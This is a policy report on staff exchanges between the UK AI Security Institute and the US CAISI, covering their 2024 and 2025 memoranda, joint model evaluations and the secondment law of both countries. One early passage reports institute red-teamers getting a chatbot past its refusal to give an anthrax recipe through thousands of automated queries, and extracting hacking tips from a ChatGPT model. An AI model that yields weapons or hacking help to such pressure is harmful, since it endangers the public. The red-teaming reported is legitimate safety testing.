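# Staff exchanges between the UK and US AI safety institutes

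## The two institutes and what their 2024 memorandum says about staff

The United Kingdom and the United States each have a small government body that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The British body is the AI Security Institute (AISI) in London. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. On 1 April 2024 the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding on AI safety. One line of it says that the institutes intend to "explore personnel exchanges".

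In a personnel exchange, someone who tests models for one government would work temporarily for the other. Few people can do this work, and industry pays them better. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House hearing in July 2026 that such experts are especially hard for government to recruit, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He wanted CAISI to be able to bring in talented people for "tours of duty".

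### AISI

Michelle Donelan, then the UK's Technology Secretary, launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI) at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Peter Kyle, by then Technology Secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* describes the change as a sharper focus on risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. That focus excludes bias and freedom of speech. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", although he announced a new criminal misuse team the same day.

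The AI Security Institute (AISI) says its tasks include testing leading systems before companies release them. It also briefs officials in the UK and allied governments on new capabilities and risks, does its own research on safeguards, and has more than £15 million in grants for outside researchers. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report of May 2026 published in The Indian Express, describes four AISI experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refuses, so they use a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions, and it eventually produces a list of materials and a recipe. AISI's red team, which attacks systems to find their weak points, also needed only about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model.

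In July 2026 the Prime Minister broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), of which AISI had been a directorate. Responsibility for AISI moves to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister, and several other departments take over the rest of DSIT's work, according to the UK government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* (22 July 2026). The department whose minister signed the 2024 memorandum therefore no longer exists, and a loan of staff would now presumably need the Cabinet Office's agreement. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, stepped back from that post at the end of September and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

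### CAISI

The US government announced its own AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same month as the British one. In June 2025 the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* set out plans to turn it into CAISI. The statement's full title describes the new centre as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science".

The US institute got a third name in autumn 2026. On 29 September, President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that the order changes no statute and that, for now, the new term generally means the same as the old one. CAISI's page at NIST is now headed Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Keeping the older abbreviation is less confusing.

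NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing and joint research on commercial systems. Both CAISI and AISI test frontier models (the most capable ones of the day), and neither has regulatory powers over the companies. But their standing differs considerably. Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* portrays AISI as influential across the British government and CAISI as technically strong but sidelined. It reports that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

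CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. The post still had no permanent holder on 8 November 2026, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials told the AP that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had relayed a report of a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House.

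Anyone in London who wants to borrow an American evaluator needs approval, but it may be hard to identify who can give it, because an acting director, the Commerce Department and the White House are all involved.

### Money and people

AISI gives its funding as £66 million per financial year. Larger published figures are easy to misread as annual budgets. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* put AISI's share of the 2025 settlement at £240 million, which would last a little under four years at £66 million a year. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million in October 2026 without specifying a period, so AISI's annual funding may be about to rise.

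CAISI received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop. A bill before the House of Representatives, H.R. 9363, would write the centre into law and give it $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the real need is closer to $100 million.

Press comparisons of the two budgets disagree. The Associated Press put CAISI's at about one-eighth of AISI's, whereas Transformer reported that AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding. At the exchange rate in the New York Times report, AISI's £66 million is about $88 million, or nearly nine times CAISI's allocation, so the Associated Press ratio is closer.

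Staff numbers are less certain. AISI claims more than 100 technical staff and also has policy, operations and strategy teams, so the New York Times figure of roughly 100 total employees looks low. Transformer reports that AISI has more than three times as many people as CAISI, which would leave CAISI with a few dozen at most. Lending an evaluator would therefore be harder for CAISI. While AISI would lose one person out of a hundred or more, CAISI would lose something like a thirtieth of its workforce, and perhaps its only specialist in some area.

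### The memorandum, clause by clause

Donelan and the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, signed the memorandum on 1 April 2024. The next day British officials published a note on it, the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024). The note opens with the creation of the two institutes and presents the memorandum as a more detailed basis for their cooperation. The main clause follows: the institutes intend to develop an "interoperable programme of work", meaning research and testing that fit together across the two bodies. Under it stand five specific intentions:

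- to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, including the methods, infrastructure and processes;
- to carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model;
- to collaborate on technical safety research;
- to explore personnel exchanges between the institutes;
- to share information across their activities, within the limits of national law and of contracts.

In the memorandum, the partners also say they remain committed to building similar collaborations with other countries and intend to work with other governments on international standards for safety testing.

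The first of the five intentions matters to a loan almost as much as the fourth, because an evaluator who already knows the host's test software and procedures can start work sooner. AISI has already made many of its tools public, including its testing software, Inspect, so evaluators can do part of that preparation without a staff exchange.

The staff clause commits the institutes to very little, since they only *intend* to *explore* exchanges. A single discussion between two officials could count as exploring them, even if the officials then dropped the idea. The clause also does not specify the number of people, length of stay, start date or who pays. The joint-testing clause does include a number, so an outsider can check whether one test took place.

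American officials made the plan for staff exchanges sound firmer. A line beneath the headline of the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* describes the institutes as developing shared capabilities through "expert personnel exchanges", without the word "exploring". Further down, the release says the institutes intend to draw on a common pool of expertise "by exploring personnel exchanges". Donelan also used "explore" when she informed Parliament on 16 April, in the UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024). The firmer wording is a press officer's shortened version, and it is poor evidence that either government promised to send anyone.

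None of these three documents reproduces the signed memorandum. The British note is explicitly a summary of "key elements", so the full text may contain provisions on costs, confidentiality or the handling of staff that the note omits. Claims about what the memorandum lacks therefore apply only to the published summary.

Its legal status also has to be inferred, because the note doesn't state it. The form suggests a non-binding document, since governments commonly use memoranda of understanding to record plans without making a treaty. The wording also suggests this, since all the activities of the two institutes come under "intend to". Other British texts are more explicit. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, which ministers signed in November 2026, states that it "does not create rights or obligations under international or domestic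 law" and makes cooperation subject to each side's laws, policies and available resources.

If the 2024 memorandum is of the same kind, it gives officials no new legal powers and brings no money for staff loans. NIST could take in a British civil servant on 2 April 2024 only if it already had the authority to do so on 31 March. CAISI's allocation did stay at $10 million from fiscal 2024 to fiscal 2026. The summary contains no deadline. The clause does give political cover to an official who proposes a loan, because they can point to a text that two cabinet-level ministers signed.

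The 2024 memorandum still seems to cover staff exchanges, although both governments that agreed it have left office. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the British government in March 2026, said that AISI had agreements in place with CAISI and other partners (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), but she did not name the memorandum or mention staff. Official language on exchanges has not become firmer since 2024. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* says that the memorandum the UK signed with Australia in May 2026 would "open the door to staff exchanges".

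### Visits, secondments and exchanges

"Personnel exchange" could cover arrangements that differ considerably in law and in cost. A loan is any arrangement in which an employee of one institute (the home institute) works for the other (the host) for a limited time. The examples in the table are invented.

| Form | Employer | Who directs the daily work | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit | Home institute | Home institute | A CAISI evaluator spends three days in London discussing test methods with AISI, then flies home. |
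| Secondment (US agencies call the nearest equivalent a detail) | Home institute | Host institute | An AISI cyber specialist joins a CAISI team for six months and stays on AISI's payroll. |
| Exchange | Each person's home institute | Each person's host institute | AISI sends its cyber specialist in spring, and CAISI sends a biologist to London in autumn. |
| Permanent move | The new institute | The new institute | An evaluator resigns from CAISI and takes a job at AISI. |
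| Remote joint work | Each person's own institute | Each person's own institute, under a common plan | Both teams test the same model from their own offices and compare results. |

Someone who works under the host's direction is on loan rather than visiting, even if they fly over for only ten days to run tests. An exchange is a pair of loans, one in each direction. The two need not overlap, which matters for a small body like CAISI because it might want to receive an evaluator in a month when it could not spare one.

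Nationality is a poor guide to whether an exchange has taken place. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, is an American who chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco after attending Harvard. AISI hired him directly rather than borrowing him from CAISI. Leung, AISI's vice-chair, has a new part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, but she is not on loan to the US government.

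### What the ministers wanted

Neither minister explained in April 2024 what the staff exchanges were for. The closest thing to a stated purpose is the phrase "collective pool of expertise" in the US Department of Commerce release. Raimondo said she expected the collaboration as a whole to give the institutes a better understanding of AI systems, more robust evaluations and more rigorous guidance. Donelan spoke even more generally, saying, "Only by working together can we address the technology's risks head on". She also told Parliament that the institutes were already aligning their scientific approaches and speeding up work on their evaluations, which would leave them well placed to test the next generation of models.

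Those aims suit a secondment of several months, which gives an evaluator time to learn how the other institute works and take its methods home. They are less suited to a short-notice loan, in which useful work begins within 14 days of the request. A host would instead want such a loan when a company has handed over a new model, the host lacks a specialist, and the results will soon be out of date. AISI released its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, which the company withheld from the public because of its hacking abilities.

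## Whether any staff were exchanged, April 2024 to late 2026

No public record has come to light of AISI or CAISI lending staff to the other. In the two and a half years after the 2024 memorandum, the institutes tested at least three models together, and their governments included staff exchange in another memorandum in September 2025.

### What counts as a loan

A stay counts as a loan if the person kept their job at the home institute, worked under the host's direction, and had a start date and an end date. A liaison officer with an open-ended posting would not count. The stay can be short, and the host need not send anyone in return, so three weeks by one AISI specialist in a CAISI team would count.

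A test like this is necessary because both British officials and the American press office used loose language. The AI Security Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* summarises the memorandum as an agreement to test models jointly, share research and model access, and "enable expert talent transfers". The summary leaves out the word "explore", and a "transfer" could also mean a change of employer.

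### Where a loan might have left a trace

The AI Security Institute (AISI) published nearly 100 blog posts between February 2024 and late October 2026, and none of their titles or summaries announces a staff loan to or from the United States. This is some evidence that no loan took place, because AISI posts about fairly small matters, such as a partnership with a voice-AI company, a security exercise by its own engineers, and its chief scientist's reasons for joining. The first American to work in an AISI team would have been an easy subject for a post, especially in 2024, when both governments were advertising their partnership.

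Parliament offers little more, since Baroness Lloyd's answer of March 2026 was silent on staff.

The negative finding rests mainly on these announcements. It does not rest on a full search of NIST's reports, freedom-of-information replies, budget documents or staff biographies, and any of those could still contain a loan. There are also ordinary reasons why a real loan might never reach the public:

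- The home institute goes on paying the salary, so a loan needs no budget line of its own.
- Governments seldom announce where their middle-ranking specialists are working, and they have more reason than usual to keep quiet about people who test models for help with weapons or hacking.
- Freedom-of-information laws produce a document only if someone asks for it, and both countries let officials withhold personal details and matters of national security.

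The lack of any mention is therefore much stronger evidence against a regular programme than against a single loan. If several people a year had moved between the institutes, there would probably be traces in job adverts, biographies and the acknowledgements of research papers. One person's six-week stay at the other institute in 2024 could easily have gone unrecorded.

### The joint tests

The two institutes have done much more to carry out the memorandum's clause on testing than its clause on staff. In late 2024 they jointly evaluated an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, both before the companies released them. The AI Security Institute posted the results on 19 November and 18 December. The memorandum had called for only one joint test, on a model that was already open to the public.

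AISI's short summaries of the two tests name both institutes as evaluators but do not specify who did which part or where they worked. An American may have spent some of that autumn in London, or a Briton in Maryland, where NIST has its headquarters. But "joint" could equally describe two teams that each ran their own tests at home and then compared results, which would not require a staff exchange.

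The next joint work to become public was on safeguards, the measures companies build in to stop their models from helping with dangerous requests. In September 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI described how both institutes had been looking for weaknesses in their systems. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits a "successful collaboration with CAISI" and does not mention lent staff. It also says the two companies gave AISI non-public tools and details of their safeguards. AISI was getting sensitive access directly from American companies, so it did not need to place someone inside an American agency to get it.

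A third joint evaluation followed in July 2026. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July, and a week later the institutes published their findings in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used two tests:

- **ExploitBench**, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, has 41 tasks in which a model must turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%. It never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The strongest models did so on 20 of the 41 tasks on average.
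- **The Last Ones** is a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps and would keep a human expert busy for roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps.

NIST treats the two institutes as a single evaluator throughout. It credits the charts to CAISI but doesn't say who ran which test or whether anyone travelled. Travel was probably unnecessary, since the model was already available and one of the two tests is public.

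The speed matters more for the question of loans. If the work began on the day of release, the institutes produced a joint publication in seven days, half of the 14 days that define short notice. This was an easy case, though. The institutes ran only a selection of cyber tests, partly because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and called the results preliminary. An unreleased American model would raise questions of access that Kimi K3 did not.

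Kimi K3 is also the only one of the three models that was clearly open to the public when the institutes tested it. On a literal reading, the institutes may not have fulfilled the April 2024 testing clause until July 2026, although their two earlier tests were more ambitious than the clause required.

### The San Francisco office and permanent moves

Seven weeks after the memorandum, AISI announced that it would open an office in San Francisco. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) gives two reasons: to "work hand in glove with the US" and to recruit on both sides of the Atlantic. The office was due to open that summer with a technical team under a research director, according to UKAuthority, a news site on British public-sector technology. The London office had just over 30 technical staff at the time.

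It is unclear whether the AI Security Institute (AISI) opened its San Francisco office. In May 2024 it said it would advertise jobs there "soon", and press coverage has largely repeated that announcement. The titles and summaries of AISI's later posts don't report an opening, and no headcount for the office has been found. AISI may have opened it quietly, kept it very small, or dropped the plan.

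Even a fully staffed office would not amount to a loan, because AISI would employ the people and direct their work. It would be an alternative to lending in some respects. AISI could hire Americans who did not want to move to London and keep evaluators close to the large AI companies without CAISI's help. The office would do less for daily contact with NIST, whose headquarters are across the country.

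The same reasoning excludes people who change employer for good. AISI has recruited many of its senior people from companies and universities, including, by February 2024, leaders from Google DeepMind and Oxford. If a CAISI evaluator left for AISI, AISI would gain some knowledge of American methods, but CAISI would lose a specialist it could not expect back. CAISI has a few dozen people at most, so a permanent move would be worse for it than a loan in almost every way.

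### The Technology Prosperity memorandum

The governments returned to the subject of staff on 18 September 2025, when they signed a memorandum called the Technology Prosperity Deal at Chequers, the British Prime Minister's country house, during President Trump's state visit. It covers AI, civil nuclear power, fusion and quantum technology. The White House published the full text as *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*. One of the AI projects it lists concerns the partnership between CAISI and AISI, in which the institutes would work towards best practice in measurement and standards, improve their understanding of the most advanced models, and pursue "exchanging talent between the Institutes".

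This is firmer than the April 2024 clause because it drops the word "explore", but it still falls short of a promise. The sentence introducing the list says only that the areas of collaboration "are intended to include" these items, and the clause gives no number of people, length of stay or date. The memorandum creates no legal obligations and commits neither side to spending money. It also gave NIST no authority to host British officials beyond what it had before 18 September 2025.

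The 2025 text also takes effect only alongside "substantive progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal, a wider trade agreement from May 2025. The 2024 memorandum took effect immediately, according to FedScoop's *Department of Commerce announces US, UK AI safety partnership*. The new condition made cooperation between two technical institutes depend, at least on paper, on negotiations about goods and tariffs.

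Those negotiations went badly, and in mid-December 2025 officials confirmed that the United States had suspended the technology deal. The Washington Examiner's *US pauses 'historic' technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025) reports that, according to the British side, Washington had been pressing for concessions in other areas of trade. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, then said publicly that work would resume once Britain made "substantial progress" in the trade talks. TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal* (2025) cites American frustration over British rules on food and industrial goods. The British government replied that it hoped to resume work as quickly as possible. None of these accounts mentions a dispute over AI testing.

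Work restarted in February 2026, but apparently not on AI. CNA's *US-UK tech deal cautiously restarts with focus on nuclear projects, FT reports* says the Financial Times reported that officials had begun to discuss civil nuclear technology and a joint summit on fusion. Reuters, which supplied CNA's story, could not immediately verify the Financial Times report. *СМИ* (2026), a summary of the same Financial Times article by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, adds that British officials were also talking to Kratsios about technology, but that the AI and quantum parts of the deal were not moving.

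The latest account is only slightly more encouraging. On 27 October 2026, Kirkwood (2026) wrote in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* that the deal was tentatively back in negotiation and only partly revived. The obstacles she lists are Britain's online safety rules and its Digital Services Tax, a 2% levy on what large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces earn from British users. The Burnham government has said it is willing to discuss the tax. She gives no sign that the clause on exchanging talent has started to operate.

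The 2024 memorandum, the institutes' earlier basis for cooperation, should survive the suspension whatever happens to the trade talks, because the White House text, by its own terms, is not meant to affect existing agreements between the two countries. The institutes also published the Kimi K3 evaluation while the larger deal was still stalled, which fits this reading.

### What Britain agreed with Canada and Australia

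Britain's agreements with two other close allies make a useful comparison, since they contain similar clauses without the same trade dispute.

The UK's partnership with Canada began with the strongest wording on exchanges. *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership*, published by the UK government in May 2024, seven weeks after the American memorandum, says the two governments "will put measures in place to facilitate professional exchanges and secondments". The UK government's summary page also lists "a new secondments initiative". The two governments committed to setting up a mechanism, whereas the American memorandum only committed the institutes to thinking about one.

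Nothing in the later Canadian text suggests that the mechanism led to a staff loan. When the two countries renewed the partnership in October 2026, they listed "exploring staff exchanges" among their plans, according to the joint text carried by The St Kitts Nevis Observer (2026). Governments with a working secondment scheme would more likely have written about continuing or expanding it. After 29 months, the Canadian wording had weakened to roughly match the original American wording. This is an inference from a diplomatic text, though, and a small loan could have gone unmentioned.

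A UK–Canada exchange scheme for AI safety is easy to confuse with a staff exchange between government institutes. Mitacs' *UK–Canada Partnership Creates Artificial Intelligence Safety Exchange Program* invited applications until 26 March 2024, before the May partnership existed. Mitacs, a Canadian organisation that funds research placements, advised applicants to talk to their supervisors first, so the scheme appears to have been for academic researchers. It is not evidence that either government's institute lent an employee.

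The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology mentioned staff exchanges when it announced the May 2026 memorandum with Australia. The Australian Government's announcement lists sharing information and expertise, doing joint research, and supporting an international network of institutes as its three aims, and does not include staff exchanges among them. Lending staff in the first months would have been difficult in any case, because Australia's institute was "currently being established", according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026).

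Britain has made four staff commitments to three allies since 2024 and renewed one of them, but no staff loan has become public. Wording about staff exchange is evidently easy to include, and it may reflect how officials draft such agreements more than what the institutes planned to do.

### Why the record is so thin

No official has publicly explained the lack of loans, so any explanation has to come from the pattern of events.

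The simplest explanation is that the institutes could do what they wanted without moving anyone. They published three joint evaluations, and nothing in AISI's summaries or NIST's report suggests that the work depended on an evaluator lent by the other institute. AISI also had its own access to the American companies. This explanation fits the whole period, including 2024, when both governments were keen on the partnership. Its weakness is that the institutes may have picked joint projects they could do from separate offices, and work that needed a specialist on site may never have started.

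A shortage of people probably played some part. In May 2024 AISI had only about 30 technical researchers and was planning to staff a second office, so it had little reason to give any up. By 2026 it had grown and could more easily have spared someone for a few months, and CAISI would have gained a specialist without losing one. A shortage is therefore a better explanation for why CAISI might not send people than for why it received none.

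Politics also partly explains the lack of publicly known staff loans. The trade dispute stalled the 2025 memorandum within three months of its signing. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Washington also limited British access to unreleased American models for a time in 2026. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then Technology Secretary, said Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, but denied that this would weaken its relationship with the United States, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). However, no loan became public in the more than nine months that the Biden administration stayed in office after signing the 2024 memorandum, and the later tension did not prevent the Kimi K3 evaluation.

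The explanation that slow rules prevented exchanges is the hardest to judge. No public document describes a proposed staff loan that was abandoned because of visas, clearances or legal powers. NIST's restrictions on foreign researchers date from 2026, too late to explain the first two years. Slow approvals could easily block a request for help within 14 days, but they explain less well why officials arranged no six-month secondment in two and a half years.

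On this evidence, remote work best explains the record as a whole, and politics explains why the firmer 2025 clause came to nothing. The Canadian case points the same way, because no loan is publicly known there despite stronger wording and the absence of the same trade dispute. The institutes may never have needed a lent evaluator badly enough to start the paperwork.

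## The legal power to lend an official and to host one

Before arranging an exchange, an institute needs the legal power to lend its own employee or host someone else's. American and British law appear to allow loans in both directions. Sending a CAISI employee to London is harder than the reverse, because the main American statute on lending specialists requires the State Department's agreement as well as NIST's.

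A US federal agency may spend money only on purposes that Congress has authorised, so it needs a statute that covers the loan of an official. British ministers have a general power to manage the civil service, and the detailed rules mostly concern who may join the civil service without competing for the job.

### Lending an American official to a foreign government

The most suitable provision is section 1451 of Title 22 of the U.S. Code, which Congress passed in 1948. It applies when another government wants the services of someone with special scientific, technical or professional qualifications, which an AI evaluator has.

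Two approvals are necessary. NIST has to agree as the employing agency, and the Secretary of State has to make or authorise the assignment. The text still gives the Secretary's role to the Director of the United States Information Agency, but Congress has since abolished that agency and transferred the relevant functions to the Secretary of State. At least one of these conditions must also hold:

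- the Secretary of State finds that the assignment is necessary in the US national interest;
- the other government agrees to reimburse the employee's pay, travel expenses and allowances;
- the other government has already advanced money, property or services.

Any one of these conditions is enough, so the national-interest finding would be unnecessary if the British government offered to pay. The cost would be small for AISI. If the evaluator earned $180,000 a year (an invented figure), six months' salary would be $90,000, or about 0.1% of AISI's annual funding, before travel and allowances. The Secretary of State would still have to authorise the loan, and section 1451 sets no deadline for a decision.

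The evaluator would remain a NIST employee with the same rights, and NIST would keep paying them. They could accept an office in the British government if NIST thought the work required it and the State Department agreed, but they could not take an oath of allegiance or receive extra pay for holding the office.

The power does not cover work on the organisation, training, operation, development or combat equipment of a foreign country's armed forces. AISI is a civilian body, so most of its testing should be unaffected. But it studies hacking and weapons, so a careful loan agreement would exclude the American official from any work AISI did for the Ministry of Defence.

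Section 1457, a neighbouring provision, would let NIST help without sending anyone. At the Secretary of State's request, an agency may perform technical services for another government on terms that both the Secretary and the agency accept. CAISI could, for example, run tests in Maryland and send AISI the results. Congress stated as policy that the government should not do such work where qualified private Americans are available and could do it adequately. This policy would be a weak objection to a test that depended on CAISI's own methods or its access to an unreleased model.

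#### Other American routes

The Foreign Assistance Act of 1961 also lets the United States lend officials. Under section 2387 in Title 22 of the U.S. Code, the head of any agency may detail an employee to a post with a foreign government once the President determines that this furthers the Act's purposes. The President has delegated that decision by executive order. The financial terms are looser than in the 1948 law, because the United States may lend the employee with full, partial or no reimbursement. The employee may not accept pay or other benefits from the foreign country. However, the Act is the main statute on American foreign aid, and lending an AI evaluator to a rich ally fits awkwardly with that purpose.

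NIST also has its own provision, which may be more useful than either of the general ones. The Constitution forbids federal office-holders to accept pay or office from a foreign state without the consent of Congress. Section 278g of Title 15 of the U.S. Code gives NIST employees that consent in advance. They may accept fellowships, lectureships or other positions from a foreign government for scientific or engineering work and keep the pay or expenses that come with them. The Secretary of Commerce must first determine that the arrangement is appropriate and consistent with US interests.

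This provision does not require the State Department's approval, and it would let AISI pay the American directly. However, it only lets the employee accept a position, and does not expressly empower NIST to assign someone to London, keep paying them there, or hold their job open. It would therefore suit a CAISI scientist who took leave to accept an AISI fellowship. If NIST meant to pay a full salary for six months of work under British direction, its lawyers would probably want section 1451 as well. The government can also sue and seek penalties from anyone who knowingly keeps foreign assistance that the provision does not cover.

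Two better-known staffing laws do not cover an exchange with AISI. Section 3343 of Title 5 allows federal agencies to detail staff to international organisations, meaning bodies in which several governments take part, but AISI belongs to one government. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act allows people to move between federal agencies and American states, local governments, universities and certain other organisations. "Intergovernmental" there refers to levels of government within the United States, so the Act does not cover a British department. CAISI could use it to borrow a computer scientist from an American university, which might ease its shortage of specialists, but not to exchange staff with AISI.

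### Hosting a British official at NIST

Section 278g, which covers NIST staff going abroad, also lets the Secretary of Commerce pay for fellowships and other financial or logistical support for foreign nationals while they do scientific or engineering work at NIST. Before Congress broadened the wording in 2022, it covered only financial help with their expenses. The recipient must not be in the service of the US government, and an AISI employee would meet that condition.

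Strictly, this is a power to spend money. Congress assumed that foreign researchers would be working at NIST and did not say in this section who may admit them or on what terms. NIST fills the gap with its own programme. According to its page *Foreign Guest Researcher Program*, updated in October 2026, the programme is open to researchers whose home university, government laboratory or other employer still employs and pays them. The candidate needs a NIST researcher willing to sponsor the work. A secondment from AISI would fit this description closely.

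Hosting a seconded evaluator as a NIST guest could raise a legal concern, because NIST describes guests as collaborating with its staff, whereas a seconded evaluator takes daily direction from the host. A British cyber specialist who helped CAISI write a new test would be an ordinary guest. But if CAISI's team leader assigned the same person part of an urgent government assessment, with a deadline and a reporting line, the arrangement would look more like unpaid federal work.

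Under 31 U.S.C. 1342, federal officials may not accept voluntary services unless another law allows it or an emergency threatens human life or property. The ban exists partly because someone who works for nothing might later claim wages that Congress never approved. An AISI employee would draw a British salary but cost NIST nothing, so NIST would at least have to consider whether the ban applies.

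It probably would not prevent the loan. Federal lawyers have traditionally distinguished voluntary service from work that a person agrees in writing to do without pay, since the agreement removes the risk of a later claim. Congress has also given NIST a specific exemption. Section 278g-1 in the U.S. Code allows NIST's director to set up a volunteer programme, subject to regulations from the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency. The work must be unpaid and must not displace a current employee or substitute for a future full-time one.

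The rule about substitutes could matter to CAISI because it is so short of staff. An AISI biologist who came for six weeks to help test one model would hardly be taking anyone's job. But if CAISI covered a vacant biologist post with one British secondee after another, the arrangement would look like a substitute for recruitment. Short loans are therefore safer under this provision than a permanent rota.

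The law treats volunteers as federal employees only for compensation if they are injured at work and for claims by other people for harm they cause. This is useful because the institutes would otherwise have to settle in their own agreement who pays if a visiting evaluator damages someone else's computer system during a test.

NIST could in principle employ a foreign scientist instead of borrowing one. Congress has exempted NIST's scientific and engineering staff from the general ban on paying non-citizens. But the special hiring power in section 278g covers permanent residents who intend to become US citizens, in fields where qualified Americans are scarce, so it would not cover someone who plans to return to AISI in six months.

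### Sending a British civil servant abroad

A British department can lend someone more easily. Section 3 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 gives the Minister for the Civil Service, a post the Prime Minister holds, the power to manage the civil service. Lending an employee to another organisation for a few months is an ordinary use of that power. Britain seems to have no counterpart to section 1451 requiring the Foreign Office to approve the loan or find it necessary in the national interest.

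Under Civil Service guidance on secondments, the department negotiates both outward and inward placements with the other organisation. The guidance advises managers to begin discussions as early as possible and to involve human resources, finance and, where necessary, lawyers. For AISI, those colleagues are now presumably in the Cabinet Office. The 2010 Act's recruitment rules do not apply to the outgoing evaluator, who is already a civil servant.

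### Bringing an American into the British civil service

The recruitment rules do matter when an American comes to the UK. The 2010 Act requires departments to choose people for the civil service on merit, after a fair and open competition, which means advertising the job publicly, allowing anyone to apply and appointing the best candidate. A competition would be useless for a loan, since AISI would already know whom it wanted and another applicant might win.

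Section 12 of the Act lets the Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, make exceptions where the needs of the civil service justify them. Its *Recruitment Principles 2018* (2018) set out ten. Exception 3 allows inward secondments from outside the civil service without competition for up to two years, which is ample for any loan the institutes are likely to want. Departments can normally use this exception on their own authority.

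The Commission must still give prior approval in several cases, including secondments of more than two years. Two other cases could easily affect a CAISI evaluator.

A department needs the Commission's approval to take the same person on secondment within 12 months of an earlier secondment. Suppose an American cyber specialist spends three weeks at AISI in March, and AISI wants them back for another three weeks in October for a newly released model. The October secondment would need approval, even though the two stays together last only six weeks. A single two-year secondment, with the person called in only when needed, might avoid the problem if the Commission accepted it as one appointment.

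The other is about pay. Anyone whose salary reaches the minimum for directors, the second-lowest of the senior civil service's four pay bands, needs approval. In March 2018 that minimum was £88,000, or about $117,000 at the exchange rate in the New York Times report on AISI, and it has probably risen since. Experienced federal scientists around Washington often earn more than $117,000. The rule applies pro rata, so short stays are not exempt, and neither are secondments where the home employer pays the whole salary. AISI would be wise to assume that the more senior CAISI evaluators would need approval.

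The rules are still roughly the same. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions* page, updated in August 2026, still lists secondments as the third exception and requires approval at senior pay levels. It is less clear about whether departments can apply this exception themselves, because the sentence allowing them to do so in most cases mentions only Exceptions 1 and 2. This may be loose drafting, but a department should check with the Commission before relying on the 2018 text.

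Internal controls have also tightened. After public interest in several appointments, the Commission reviewed how departments had used their delegated powers in July and August 2024. It recommended fuller approval forms, a clear written justification for each case and several stages of authorisation. By the time of a follow-up that began in December 2025, about half of the organisations had carried out the recommendations in full and the rest in part. These are sensible safeguards against favouritism, but each extra approval makes it harder to bring in an American within 14 days.

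Exception 3 treats the secondee as an appointee to the civil service, and every appointee must be able to comply with the Civil Service Code's requirements of honesty, integrity, objectivity and impartiality. An American official could presumably meet these requirements while still working for NIST, although the loan agreement would need to set out what happens if the two governments give conflicting instructions. On the American side, section 1451 allows service "to or in cooperation with" another government. A CAISI evaluator who worked alongside AISI's team for ten days without holding a British post might therefore not need a civil service appointment.

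### The defence exchanges

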